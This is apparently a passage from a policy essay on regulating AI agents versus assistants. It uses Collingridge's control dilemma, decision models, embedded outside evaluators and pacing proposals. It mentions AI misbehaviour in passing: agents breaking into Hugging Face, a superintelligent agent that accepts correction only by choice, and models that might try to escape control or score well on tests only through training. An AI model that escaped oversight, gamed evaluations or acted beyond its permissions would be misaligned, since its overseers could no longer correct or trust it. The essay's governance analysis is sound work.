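An example with invented numbers combines these considerations. It covers two periods of perhaps a few years each. In each period, agents are worth 10 more than assistants. With probability p, they turn out to be harmful. Harmful agents cause society a net loss of 100 in the second period unless somebody withdraws them first. Withdrawing them costs K, which is less than 100 and includes rehiring staff and rewriting software.

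The decision-maker can wait, letting agents spread and restricting them later if necessary. Wide use reveals by the end of the first period whether agents are harmful. Or the decision-maker can restrict agents from the start, so that people use assistants instead, and run small trials. With probability q, the trials reveal whether agents are harmful. If they don't, the restriction stays.

Waiting brings 10 in the first period. In the second it brings another 10 if agents are harmless and costs K if they are harmful, so on average it is worth

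10 + 10(1 − p) − pK

Holding back brings nothing in the first period. It brings 10 in the second, but only if agents are harmless and the trials show it, so it is worth

10q(1 − p)

Holding back is better when the second amount exceeds the first, which happens when

p > (20 − 10q) / (10 + K − 10q)

The table shows how likely harm must be before holding back becomes the better choice.

| Chance that trials reveal the truth (q) | Cheap withdrawal (K = 30) | Expensive withdrawal (K = 90) |
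|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.13 |

With a 30% chance of harm and good trials, if withdrawal costs 30, waiting is worth 8 and holding back 5.6, so agents should spread. If withdrawal costs 90, waiting is worth −10 and holding back is still worth 5.6, so holding back is better. The advice changes only because withdrawal costs more. Two people who agree about how dangerous agents are can therefore disagree about what to do, if one is thinking of household shopping and the other of a firm that has closed its accounts department.

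Better trials make holding back more attractive because a restriction does less harm when it is likely to end as soon as it proves unnecessary. If the restriction became entrenched and nobody would ever lift it, even excellent trials would be no better than trials that never succeed, and the thresholds would return to those in the first row. A regulator who cannot promise to lift a restriction therefore needs stronger evidence of harm before imposing it.

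Assistants can also cause harm. Suppose that holding agents back leads people to rely more on assistants, with an expected harm of 5. If trials are good, the threshold rises from 0.13 to about 0.18 when agents are hard to withdraw, and from 0.375 to 0.53 when they are easy to withdraw. In the second case, holding back would be justified only if harm were more likely than not. Anyone who assumes that assistants are harmless will therefore restrict agents too early.

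### When nobody knows the probability

The formula needs a value for p. For some harms nobody has a defensible one, and other harms are not yet on anybody's list.

According to Lawfare, many writers on regulation think precaution may be justified when a new technology poses a nontrivial but uncertain risk of catastrophe. Policymakers can then follow a "maximin" rule and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome is 10 − K for waiting and 0 for holding back, so the rule favours holding back whenever K exceeds 10, even if the chance of harm is one in a million. The word "nontrivial" is meant to exclude such cases, but deciding which risks are trivial requires a rough estimate of p.

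A range is often more useful than a single figure. A brief by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends other ways of handling uncertainty and gives the example of someone who has seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is then between one in six and four in six, depending on the other three sides. Suppose the estimate for agents could only be narrowed to the same range, about 0.17 to 0.67. With good trials and expensive withdrawal, the threshold of 0.13 lies below the whole range, so holding back is right whatever the exact figure. With no trials and cheap withdrawal, the threshold of 0.50 falls inside the range, so the right choice depends on where in the range the true figure lies.

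The other two quantities matter whatever the value of p. Making withdrawal easier improves the result of waiting without making holding back any worse, and better trials improve the result of holding back without making waiting any worse. A government or funder that cannot decide between the two policies can still work on both improvements. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* follows a similar logic for AI in general. Its proposals include technology for checking that countries keep to AI agreements, and diplomacy now to keep later cooperation possible.

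Such measures still cost something, and how much to spend on them depends on p. Cutting the cost of withdrawal from 90 to 30 is worth 60p to someone who waits. If p is 0.3, that is 18, nearly as much as the total agents could add over both periods. If p is 0.01, it is 0.6. Raising q from 0 to 0.8 is worth 8(1 − p) to someone who holds back, or close to 8 if harm is unlikely. So people who think agents are probably safe have more reason than others to pay for good trials while a restriction lasts. A very rough estimate of p is enough for deciding to spend a little on both measures, but not for deciding to spend a lot on either.

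### Where the example misleads

The most dangerous assumption in waiting is that evidence will arrive before harm does. Kolt and colleagues argue that in tightly connected systems, such as financial markets, a small failure can spread before anyone understands it. The case for strong intervention may then weaken even as the evidence improves. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best while little is known about the disease and may achieve nothing once it is everywhere.

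We can add this to the example. Suppose that withdrawal costs 30, but that in half of the cases where agents are harmful, the full damage of 100 occurs before anyone can withdraw them, as in a sudden market crash. The average cost of harmful agents is then 65 instead of 30, and with good trials the threshold falls from 0.375 to 0.18. The same calculation applies if the damage, such as a slow loss of skill, is so gradual that half the time nobody notices it in the first period. In both kinds of case, waiting does not bring a usable warning.

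Another assumption is that whoever can withdraw harmful agents will do so. A company that withdraws an agent pays most of the cost itself, while much of the damage from keeping it may fall on other people. If withdrawal would cost the company 30 and it would bear only 20 of the 100 in damage, it has a financial reason to keep the agent running, even when it knows the agent is harmful. If society has waited, it then bears the full 100. The same gap between private and public interest makes firms adopt too early in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, and better evidence does not close it.

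The example also ignores that agents may be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. A decision-maker can wait on the first while restricting agents in the second, so the calculation is better done with a separate K and q for each job. A firm may find it easy to take travel bookings back from an agent but very hard to take back customer service.

The answer also depends on who is deciding. The example assumes one decision-maker for the whole of society. A single hospital that holds agents back can learn from hospitals that use them, so its q may be high even if it runs no trials of its own. Any one hospital therefore loses little by waiting, provided that the others publish what goes wrong. If every hospital waits, however, there will be nobody to learn from, and somebody will have to pay for trials.

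## Testing how easily a decision could be corrected

In the worked example, the right choice depended as much on the loss from withdrawing agents as on the chance that they were harmful. Collingridge built his method around losses of this kind. He advised decision-makers to ask, for each option, what would happen if it turned out to be a mistake.

### Four tests and four costs

Genus and Stirling describe several strategies that Collingridge recommended. Four of them can serve as tests.

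- Corrigibility is how quickly and cheaply people could discover that a decision was mistaken and put it right.
- Controllability is how effectively, quickly and cheaply society could redirect a whole technology, as well as fix particular errors.
- Flexibility is how far a decision leaves other options open.
- Insensitivity to error is how little the final result would suffer if the decision were wrong.

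In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), the philosopher Marvin Croy, the method's most useful critic, quotes Collingridge as calling the first three equivalent. They usually go together, but a firm might be able to correct a faulty agent within an hour and still have nobody left who could do the job without it.

The tests rest on four quantities: the cost of monitoring, the cost of error, the response time and the control cost. A firm that lets an agent pay its invoices could combine them like this:

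yearly cost = M + n × (d × t + K)

M is the amount the firm spends on monitoring each year, and n is the number of mistakes. The response time, t, is the number of days it takes someone to correct a mistake. Each mistake costs the firm d pounds a day until then, so the cost of error is d × t. The control cost, K, is the price of the remedy itself.

Suppose a mistake loses a firm £40 a day and costs £300 to put right. If the firm relies on a quarterly audit, monitoring costs £1,000 a year and the response time averages 50 days, so each mistake costs £2,300. If someone checks the payments daily, monitoring costs £9,000 a year and the response time falls to 6 days, so each mistake costs £540. The daily check costs £8,000 more a year and saves £1,760 per mistake, so it is worthwhile if there are at least five mistakes a year.

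Collingridge's term "control cost" can be confusing. Genus and Stirling define it as the cost of applying a remedy, which is low when a decision is easy to control. But in a passage that Croy quotes, Collingridge writes that people usually accept high control costs in exchange for corrigibility. The two statements are consistent only if the second refers to the cost of staying ready to correct mistakes, which is part of M in the invoice example.

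When nobody knows the control cost in advance, Collingridge prefers options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less money. For example, a firm that rents an agent by the month can stop paying for it, but can't recover money it has spent rebuilding its accounting software around the agent.

### The hedging circle

The energy planners in Collingridge's hedging circle thought they were being careful. If planners expect demand of between 80 and 120 units, and a unit of shortage would cost ten times as much as a unit of idle capacity, building for 120 seems prudent. The extra supply later raises demand to meet it.

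Their sum leaves out the cost of committing to one kind of large power station instead of smaller local generators or better insulation. The forecast may not be neutral either. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy* notes that people may use projections of rapidly growing demand to push for new power stations. Gharde's *The promise and the proof* (2025) looks back at British energy scenarios from twenty years ago and finds that some established measures to reduce demand worked, while some new technologies did not.

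AI companies could be entering a similar circle. They build data centres because they expect agents to need them. If capacity is plentiful, agents become cheap, firms hand them more work, and the forecast looks right. Assistants, which need much less computing, correspond to insulation in the energy planners' case. The circle is not yet complete, since Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power before any surplus.

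Collingridge objected to nuclear power's long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and special infrastructure, and he treated these features as general signs of inflexibility. He also found them in prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. Their size can make such projects cheaper to run as long as nothing goes wrong. As a product, an agent has none of these signs, since a company can change it in an afternoon. The data centres that run it have all four, although their owners could also use them for assistants.

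### Croy's objection

Croy accepts that corrigibility is valuable, but argues that Collingridge's method needs the foresight that Collingridge says nobody has. Staying able to correct a decision costs money, and a developer cannot spend everything on finding and fixing errors. Deciding how much to spend requires an estimate of the costs of monitoring and of error. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody foresaw the pollution or could measure it. People are least able to estimate the cost of the corrigible option early on, when Collingridge most wants them to choose it.

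The invoice example has the same weakness. The daily check pays for itself if there are at least five mistakes a year, but the firm has to guess whether there will be that many.

Croy raises a similar problem with flexibility. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number left is practically infinite either way. Flexibility therefore depends on how many desirable options remain, and identifying those requires a forecast. As for controllability, mistakes are certain to happen, but that alone does not justify extensive preparation, because they may be rare or trivial. When a problem is urgent, as with the search for an AIDS treatment, a less flexible approach may be the reasonable choice.

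Collingridge compared a decision-maker to someone steering a system through surroundings that nobody can predict. He argued that people can judge a system's flexibility without knowing what the system will encounter, because flexibility is a property of the system itself. Croy replies that people build technology for a net benefit, and that knowing how flexible a system is doesn't show whether the flexibility is worth what they give up for it. If people really knew nothing about what the system would encounter, they might as well choose at random.

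This is a strong objection to sacrificing a lot for corrigibility, but it is weaker when the sacrifice is small. If two agents cost the same and do the same work, but only one keeps a record of its actions, a firm can choose that one without a forecast. General records can also reveal harms that nobody predicted. Britain was already registering deaths in 1908 for reasons unrelated to cars, and a rise in deaths from lung disease can show up in such a register before anyone knows the cause.

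Croy's repair drops the claim that ignorance is total. Foresight comes in degrees. For example, people in 1990 could predict the effects of electric cars far better than people in 1908 could predict those of petrol cars. When little is known, he recommends developing varied options and making sure that some are corrigible. As predictions improve, variety matters less and developers can concentrate on the best options. He also recommends developing slowly to leave more time to react to mistakes.

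The revised rule requires much less foresight than Collingridge's original, but it does not determine how much a funder should spend on the corrigible options. Assistants are in no danger of disappearing from public use. But there is already little variety inside OpenAI, where the agent Codex produces nearly all the text that models generate for staff.

### Croy's choice between two kinds of software

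Croy applied his version of the method to a choice in educational software that closely resembles the one between assistants and agents. Some developers were building expert systems, which made decisions that teachers had made before. One such system, from 1989, eventually replaced graduate teaching assistants in evaluating students' work. Other developers were building decision support systems, which gave teachers information and analysis but left the decisions to them.

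Expert systems were attractive because they could tutor students individually. Croy cites research in which students with their own tutor scored two standard deviations higher than students in ordinary classes of thirty. No school could afford a human tutor for every child, but a computer could teach almost any number of them and repeat a lesson as often as needed.

Croy nevertheless judged decision support systems easier to correct. Students and classrooms vary unpredictably, and teachers can adapt what they know to a new situation, sometimes after seeing a single case. He argued that systems that relied more on computers would be less versatile and harder to correct unless computers came to match people's judgement and learning. He wanted developers to pursue decision support as vigorously as expert systems, but he did not ask them to stop building expert systems.

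### What remains when computers judge well

The trial of GPT-4 with doctors and the planted commands in Claude Code suggest that Croy's condition no longer holds for many tasks that call for judgement. People and models are more evenly matched at learning from corrections. A teacher remembers a correction, while someone generally has to save it in a deployed model's instructions or retrain the model. Once that is done, the correction can reach every copy at once, whereas retraining thousands of teachers takes years.

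The argument from versatility has therefore lost much of its force. But Croy claimed both that people do the work better and that their decisions are easier to correct, and a machine can do the work better without its decisions being as easy to correct. As its work improves, people may find its remaining mistakes harder to recognise, especially if they no longer do such work themselves. Teachers who still mark essays can also carry on if a school withdraws its marking software, even if the software marks better than they do.

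AI safety researchers use "corrigible" differently, to describe a system that lets authorised people correct it or shut it down. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes such a system from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. An agent could be fully corrigible in this sense while the decision to rely on it was hard to correct. For example, a firm might be able to switch off its agent but have nobody else who can do the accounts. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo its earlier mistakes. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that an agent that accepts changes to its goals may do significant damage before anyone requests them.

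The two senses become harder to separate as systems grow more capable. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a superintelligent agent that accepted correction would be accepting limits it could overcome. It might do so because its designers had given it the right values, or because it had decided for itself that keeping people's trust was worthwhile. In either case, people could reverse their decision only because the agent let them. The alternative is to build limits that hold however capable the agent is, which nobody has shown how to do for a superintelligent one. Depending on the agent's permission is a much better reason for caution than Croy's doubts about computers' judgement, though it does not apply to a program that pays invoices today.

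### Applying the tests to assistants and agents

Agents do better on **corrigibility** than their reputation suggests, because they can log each command and when it ran. A firm can trace an agent's payment to the wrong supplier back to the instruction that caused it, whereas if a clerk makes the same mistake after reading an assistant's summary, the record of the conversation may not show why. But a log helps only if somebody reads it, as OpenAI found with its agents' message board. Also, neither assistants nor agents keep a record of the skills people lose.

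**Controllability.** Providers can change hosted assistants and hosted agents equally fast, and neither providers nor governments can recall a downloaded model. The difference is in how quickly customers can change. If a regulator tells firms to put people back in charge of payments, firms that still employ those people will comply quickly, and the rest will take longer. Assistants therefore do better on this test, and their advantage grows as firms cut jobs.

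**Flexibility.** Assistants have their clearest advantage here. A firm that uses them keeps its staff and can move to agents later, as OpenAI's departments did in about ten months, while a firm that has let its staff go may need a year or more to move back. Managers can easily overestimate their ability to move back. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) argues that an alternative is feasible only relative to a particular decision, an acceptable standard of service, the resources available and a deadline. The claim that a firm could always go back to clerks means little until someone has specified how many invoices they would process, by when and at what cost. Croy's caveat also applies, because a firm that has never used agents has given up the option of adopting them both quickly and competently.

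**Insensitivity to error.** The harm an agent's mistakes can do depends more on its permissions than on its design. An agent that sorts e-mail can do little worse than misfile a message, whereas one with a company's bank details can empty an account. Spending limits, backups and delays before deletion reduce the harm. The person who acts on an assistant's advice is a safeguard, but a weak one if they have stopped reading the advice, and weaker still when the user is a distressed teenager and the conversation itself does the harm. Copies of an agent also share its faults, so a mistake that one firm could absorb may be serious if thousands of copies make it on the same day.

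A firm could thus make an agent do fairly well on all four tests by limiting its permissions, reading its logs and keeping enough staff to replace it. Each of these measures reduces the savings that made the agent attractive.

### What to watch

Collingridge's method depends on monitoring, which he described as "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error". Croy distinguishes this from ordinary evaluation, which checks whether a product works. For example, a tutoring program may raise test scores but make pupils less willing to help one another, and an evaluation of test scores would miss that second effect.

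Nobody can list every effect to monitor, so Croy starts with what people value. For schools, his examples include concern for individuals, cooperation, privacy and equal opportunity. For AI at work, a similar list might include staff who can do their jobs without AI, customers who can reach a person, and someone accountable for each mistake. The European Environment Agency also recommends long-term monitoring, based on its case studies of environmental and health hazards.

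A technology can change the values by which people judge it. The philosophers Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek made this point about the Collingridge dilemma in *Ethics from Within* (2019). They studied online discussions of Google Glass, spectacles with a camera and a small display, and found people working out new meanings of privacy as they argued about it. This makes the dilemma's prediction problem harder, because people need to foresee both what a technology will do and what they will then think of it.

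Something similar may happen with agents. Sending a letter without reading it seems careless today, but it may seem normal once agents handle most correspondence. People monitoring the effects of agents would then find many letters sent unread and nobody who objected. This change in standards need not be a mistake, since hardly anyone regrets no longer memorising telephone numbers, but it could also be a loss that people have stopped noticing. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that people are already revising their criteria for judging AI, and warns against both clinging to the old ones and concluding that no criteria are defensible.

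One precaution is to write down now what is being measured and why, so that people who want to drop a measure in 2030 can argue with the reason for it. It also helps to measure what people can do as well as how satisfied they are, because satisfaction adapts more easily.

### Evaluators inside the AI companies

In late 2026 the leading AI companies began giving outsiders a much closer view of their work. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, with company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, so they cannot hold shares in the company. It cannot veto METR's reports. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and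 was in early talks with Hugging Face, which agents from a rival of Anthropic had broken into three months earlier.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These terms improve on an older agreement, under which Anthropic could have vetoed a review published on 20 October, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions to that review. Under the newer terms, METR may disclose that Anthropic has removed something and whether the findings depended on it. METR used that right within weeks, in its assessment of the pace of Anthropic's research.

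Close access to Anthropic has already exposed one misleading impression. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same report called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

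Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it as an auditor. METR's later criticism of the August report shows that it will contradict Anthropic in public, so the charge of dependence looks overstated, but Anthropic can still withdraw METR's authority. *Who Can Change Course?* holds that correction requires evidence to reach somebody who can change what is done, and that an advisory panel does not meet this requirement if its findings never reach the people who control contracts or deployment. METR's findings do reach Anthropic's managers, but the managers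 are free to ignore them.

Another limit is that the evaluators study only risks from the AI companies' own models and research, where dependence on agents is growing fastest. Nobody has placed a similar team in a hospital or an accounts department to find out whether the staff can still do the work themselves.

### The Kehoe problem

Collingridge warned that monitoring fails when a few experts dominate a field. Genus and Stirling call this the Kehoe problem, after Robert Kehoe, who from the 1920s was the leading American authority on lead. General Motors hired him in 1924 to investigate hazards at the plants that made the lead additive for petrol. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) reports that the industry then built him a laboratory, paid nearly all his salary and financed most of his research. Kehoe described the laboratory as the only source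 of new information on safe levels of lead.

At the government's 1925 conference on leaded petrol, Kehoe promised that the industry would stop selling it if anyone showed an actual hazard. This left critics to prove harm without data, though it sounded scientific. A government committee urged further publicly funded research, but the Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice and left it to the industry. The European Environment Agency reports that the makers of the lead additive and General Motors conducted and funded every study of it for the next forty years.

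Kehoe's early research compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and not very harmful, although both groups had been breathing the same air. After critics objected, he studied farmers in a remote Mexican village, found lead in them too, and took this as further evidence that it was natural. Independent scientists later showed that people's bodies contained hundreds of times more lead than before industrialisation. Such an error would not normally last long, but almost nobody outside the industry could repeat the work.

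METR is in a better position than Kehoe was. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, only free use of the models, and METR tells readers when a company has removed evidence. But AI evaluation is a small field, and METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment it ran earlier in 2026 that covered Google and Meta as well as those two companies. A flaw in METR's methods could therefore affect what the public knows about all four.

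That risk is serious because the methods are unsettled. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that good scores may mean only that training taught a model to do well on the tests. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing independently, wants the evidence published so that standards do not rest on private judgement. Publication is the best protection against a new Kehoe, and redactions weaken it. Having four assessors at OpenAI also helps, if they check one another's conclusions instead of dividing the subject between them.

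### What would reverse the decision

A decision can be corrected in practice only if somebody has said what would count as a mistake, ideally before the results arrive, while nobody knows whom they will favour. The table gives some possible results for a firm choosing between an assistant and an agent to handle its invoices. The measures and limits are only examples, and a hospital would need stricter ones.

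| What to watch | Who could watch | Result that favours the agent | Result that favours the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of mistakes per 1,000 invoices | The firm, with an outside auditor | Lower than with the assistant for a full year | Higher, or any single loss above a set limit |
| Deliberately planted errors | The seller or an independent tester | Automated checks catch more than staff do | Staff catch more |
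| Staff's work without AI | The employer | No worse among staff who use the agent | Clearly worse among staff who use the agent |
| A practice day with the agent switched off | The firm | Staff clear the urgent invoices | Suppliers go unpaid |

The tests may give conflicting results. On planted errors, experience with Claude Code already favours an agent with automated checks, but the firm might find on its practice day that it has no staff left who know the suppliers. It could then keep the agent and rehire one or two clerks, since the problem would be missing staff rather than the agent's accuracy.

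A restriction can also remove the evidence that would show it to be unnecessary. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that a rule about what language models may say might suppress the argument that would expose its defect, so a lack of criticism is poor evidence that the rule works. If the firm bans agents completely, the first row of the table will never contain any figures for them. The firm needs to keep a small trial running, perhaps on invoices below £100.

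Not every organisation can experiment like this. According to the STEPS Centre's *When ignorance does more than you think*, control-room operators of large critical infrastructure avoid unstudied conditions as vigilantly as they can, because their job is to keep the whole system running. Organisations that run electricity grids should therefore let others make the first mistakes with agents, and will depend on them to publish those mistakes.

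## Choosing a way to steer

There are at least five kinds of measure for favouring assistants over agents. The mildest is to pay for better assistants, and the strictest is to forbid agents that work without human control.

### Funding systems that do not act

A funder can support ordinary assistants or research into AI that has no goals of its own. The best-known such research project is "Scientist AI", which Yoshua Bengio and several co-authors proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Bengio is the computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report. Scientist AI is meant to explain the world from observations, instead of acting in it to imitate or please people.

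The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The usual mathematics for this is Bayesian. The system does not pick one theory, but weights each by how probable it is given the data and averages their answers:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

The sum runs over all the theories. There are far too many to list, so in practice a neural network has to approximate it.

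The same machinery could act as a guardrail on agents. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's action is harmful and block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold. Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder. One theory, with a weight of 0.9, is that the folder holds temporary files, so deleting it has a 1% chance of doing harm. The other, with a weight of 0.1, is that it holds a company's only customer records, so deleting it has a 95% chance of doing harm. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 10%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would block the command. A system that used only its most likely theory would have estimated the risk at 1% and allowed the command. The guardrail works here only because the second theory was on the list, and it would give no weight to a harm that none of its theories covered.

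Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build the system. At its launch in June 2025, it had 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. By August it had raised more than $35 million, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). At the spending rate Bengio expected, $35 million would last until about March 2027.

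LawZero argues that agency rests on several pillars, including affordances (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness, and that a system can understand the world deeply without preferring any particular future. It worries that systems trained to imitate people and achieve outcomes may become goal-directed without anyone intending it. Its main recent result, announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), is a mathematical safety case that sets out a framework for a predictor that makes honest predictions and pursues no goals. The argument depends on assumptions that a real trained network may not satisfy. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing core components at scale, so a finished system that people could compare with Claude or GPT still seems some way off.

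Funding requires very little foresight, because the funder only has to think that this kind of system might be worth having and can stop funding it at the next renewal.

The obvious objection, which Gwern made in 2016, is that agents will outcompete assistants whatever anyone funds. The best reply is that the guardrail doesn't have to compete with agents, since firms that use agents could buy it. But this means no longer trying to replace agents. Where an agent does a job as well as a supervised assistant and more cheaply, most firms will choose the agent unless law or liability changes the price. The objection therefore holds against the hope that grants alone will keep businesses using assistants. It is weaker against the smaller aim of keeping a good alternative available in case agents turn out badly.

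Another objection is that anyone can turn a question-answering model into an agent with a short program. LawZero's approach partly answers this, because the user supplies the goal and the means of acting, while the model adds no hidden goal of its own and could still give honest answers about side effects. But a person with a bad goal would still get a capable agent. A company that hosts the model could detect such use and cut the customer off. The objection still holds for open-weight models, because nobody could do this once a user has downloaded the model.

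### Safer defaults for permissions and logs

The next measure is to allow agents but change their default settings. Mitchell and colleagues call for reliable override systems, clear boundaries on where agents may operate, and new ways to verify that agents stay within those boundaries. A company can build such boundaries into a product's default settings, and a regulator can require it to do so.

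For example, an agent might start with permission to read files but not delete them, and with no access to money until its owner grants it. Mitchell and colleagues noted in early 2025 that technology companies had so far refrained from releasing agents that buy things on their own, because an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. Companies were already setting this limit without a rule that required it.

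Logs need better defaults too. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent that uses the same screens as a person can delete files, impersonate someone on social media or spend money from a stored card without setting off any warning. Most software keeps some record of these actions, but it may show only that the account's owner took them. If software labeled the agent's actions by default, a bank or an auditor could distinguish them from the owner's.

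Few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, so requiring approval for every action is a less promising default than it sounds. It would probably be better to combine an automated check on routine actions, a delay before deletions take effect, and human approval for a small number of large decisions.

A company setting defaults like these needs to know which actions are hard to undo, which is already fairly clear for payments, deletions and messages. A mistaken default wastes some of users' time and annoys them until the next update. But a company can loosen a setting as easily as it tightened it, as Anthropic did in August when it made the more autonomous mode standard in Claude Code. A legal minimum would prevent this, but it would do little about people who run an open-weight agent at home, since they choose their own settings.

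### Releasing agents in stages

A company can also offer an agent to a few users, or for a few tasks, and widen access as evidence comes in. Anthropic is doing something like this with its models. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it has also postponed full use of one such model by its own staff. Both steps apply to whole models, including any assistants that would have run on them. Widening access gradually would suit an agent at least as well, as it suited Waymo's robotaxis.

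Larger stages reveal more about an agent's failure rate. If an agent does n jobs without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because an agent with that rate would get through n jobs without one about one time in twenty. After a clean trial of 3,000 jobs, the rate could therefore still be one in 1,000. If the company then went straight to a million jobs a day, it might see 1,000 failures a day. Running a second stage of 30,000 jobs before that expansion would, if it were also clean, lower the upper limit to one in 10,000.

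This calculation assumes that failures are independent and conditions stay the same. Copies of one agent share faults, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Criminals may not bother to attack an agent that a few hundred people use, and sellers will not redesign their websites for it. Staged release therefore catches ordinary accidents well but reveals little about what happens once nearly everyone has an agent.

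The company has to decide beforehand what counts as a serious failure and be able to detect one. Too much caution delays a useful product by a few months for some people. If the company releases a hosted agent too hastily, it can narrow access again, which is easy as long as few firms depend on the agent. An open-weight model has no later stages, because its first release is permanent.

### A wait before the next model

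The fourth measure applies to the AI companies' own research, where people already rely heavily on agents. According to *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), in June 2026 Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors, a process usually called recursive self-improvement.

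On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It now has 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. The tools would have option value, since developing them commits nobody to using them.

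Dario Amodei went further in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models, with power to block both release and internal training.
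- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days, during which it may still use a new model for safety and security work. It has also postponed training its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. Amodei calls the steps experiments and says the company may lengthen the wait.

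The cost of waiting depends on how much the new model would have helped. If research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of w days costs

w × (1 − 1/s)

days of progress. The values of s in the table are invented.

| Speed of research with the new model | Loss from a 14-day wait | Loss from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 days | 15 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 45 days |

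This makes the proposal attractive, because the rule is a small burden if new models add little to the pace of research, and it slows companies most when each model greatly speeds up work on its successor. But even then, 14 days is a mild restraint.

Many people object that other countries will not follow. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A six-month lead would cover about twelve 90-day waits if each set American companies back 15 days, but only four if each set them back 45 days. Amodei also wants tighter export controls to slow China down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. This seems a sufficient answer for a wait of a few weeks, but it is much less convincing for a restriction that lasts for years, which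 would need an agreement with China.

The same objection is more serious when a single company acts alone. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and two 45-day waits would use up a three-month lead. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for its latest Gemini model's gains the day before Amodei published the essay. Such competition probably explains why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself and 60 to 90 for everybody.

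A waiting rule is also difficult to apply, because someone must judge which models are significantly more capable than their predecessors and which work counts as improving the next one. A program that finds faults in training code, for example, helps with both security and capability. Evaluators inside the companies could see how staff use a model, but somebody would still have to decide which uses count. The rule is easier to undo, since Anthropic can drop its own wait at any time and a legislature could give a legal one an expiry date.

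Some critics doubt whether companies should be making these decisions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's first essay on the subject by pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. Karpf favours regulation, but not by the industry itself. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's safety practices are better than some but still badly inadequate, and that its efforts to stay in the lead push other companies to race too.

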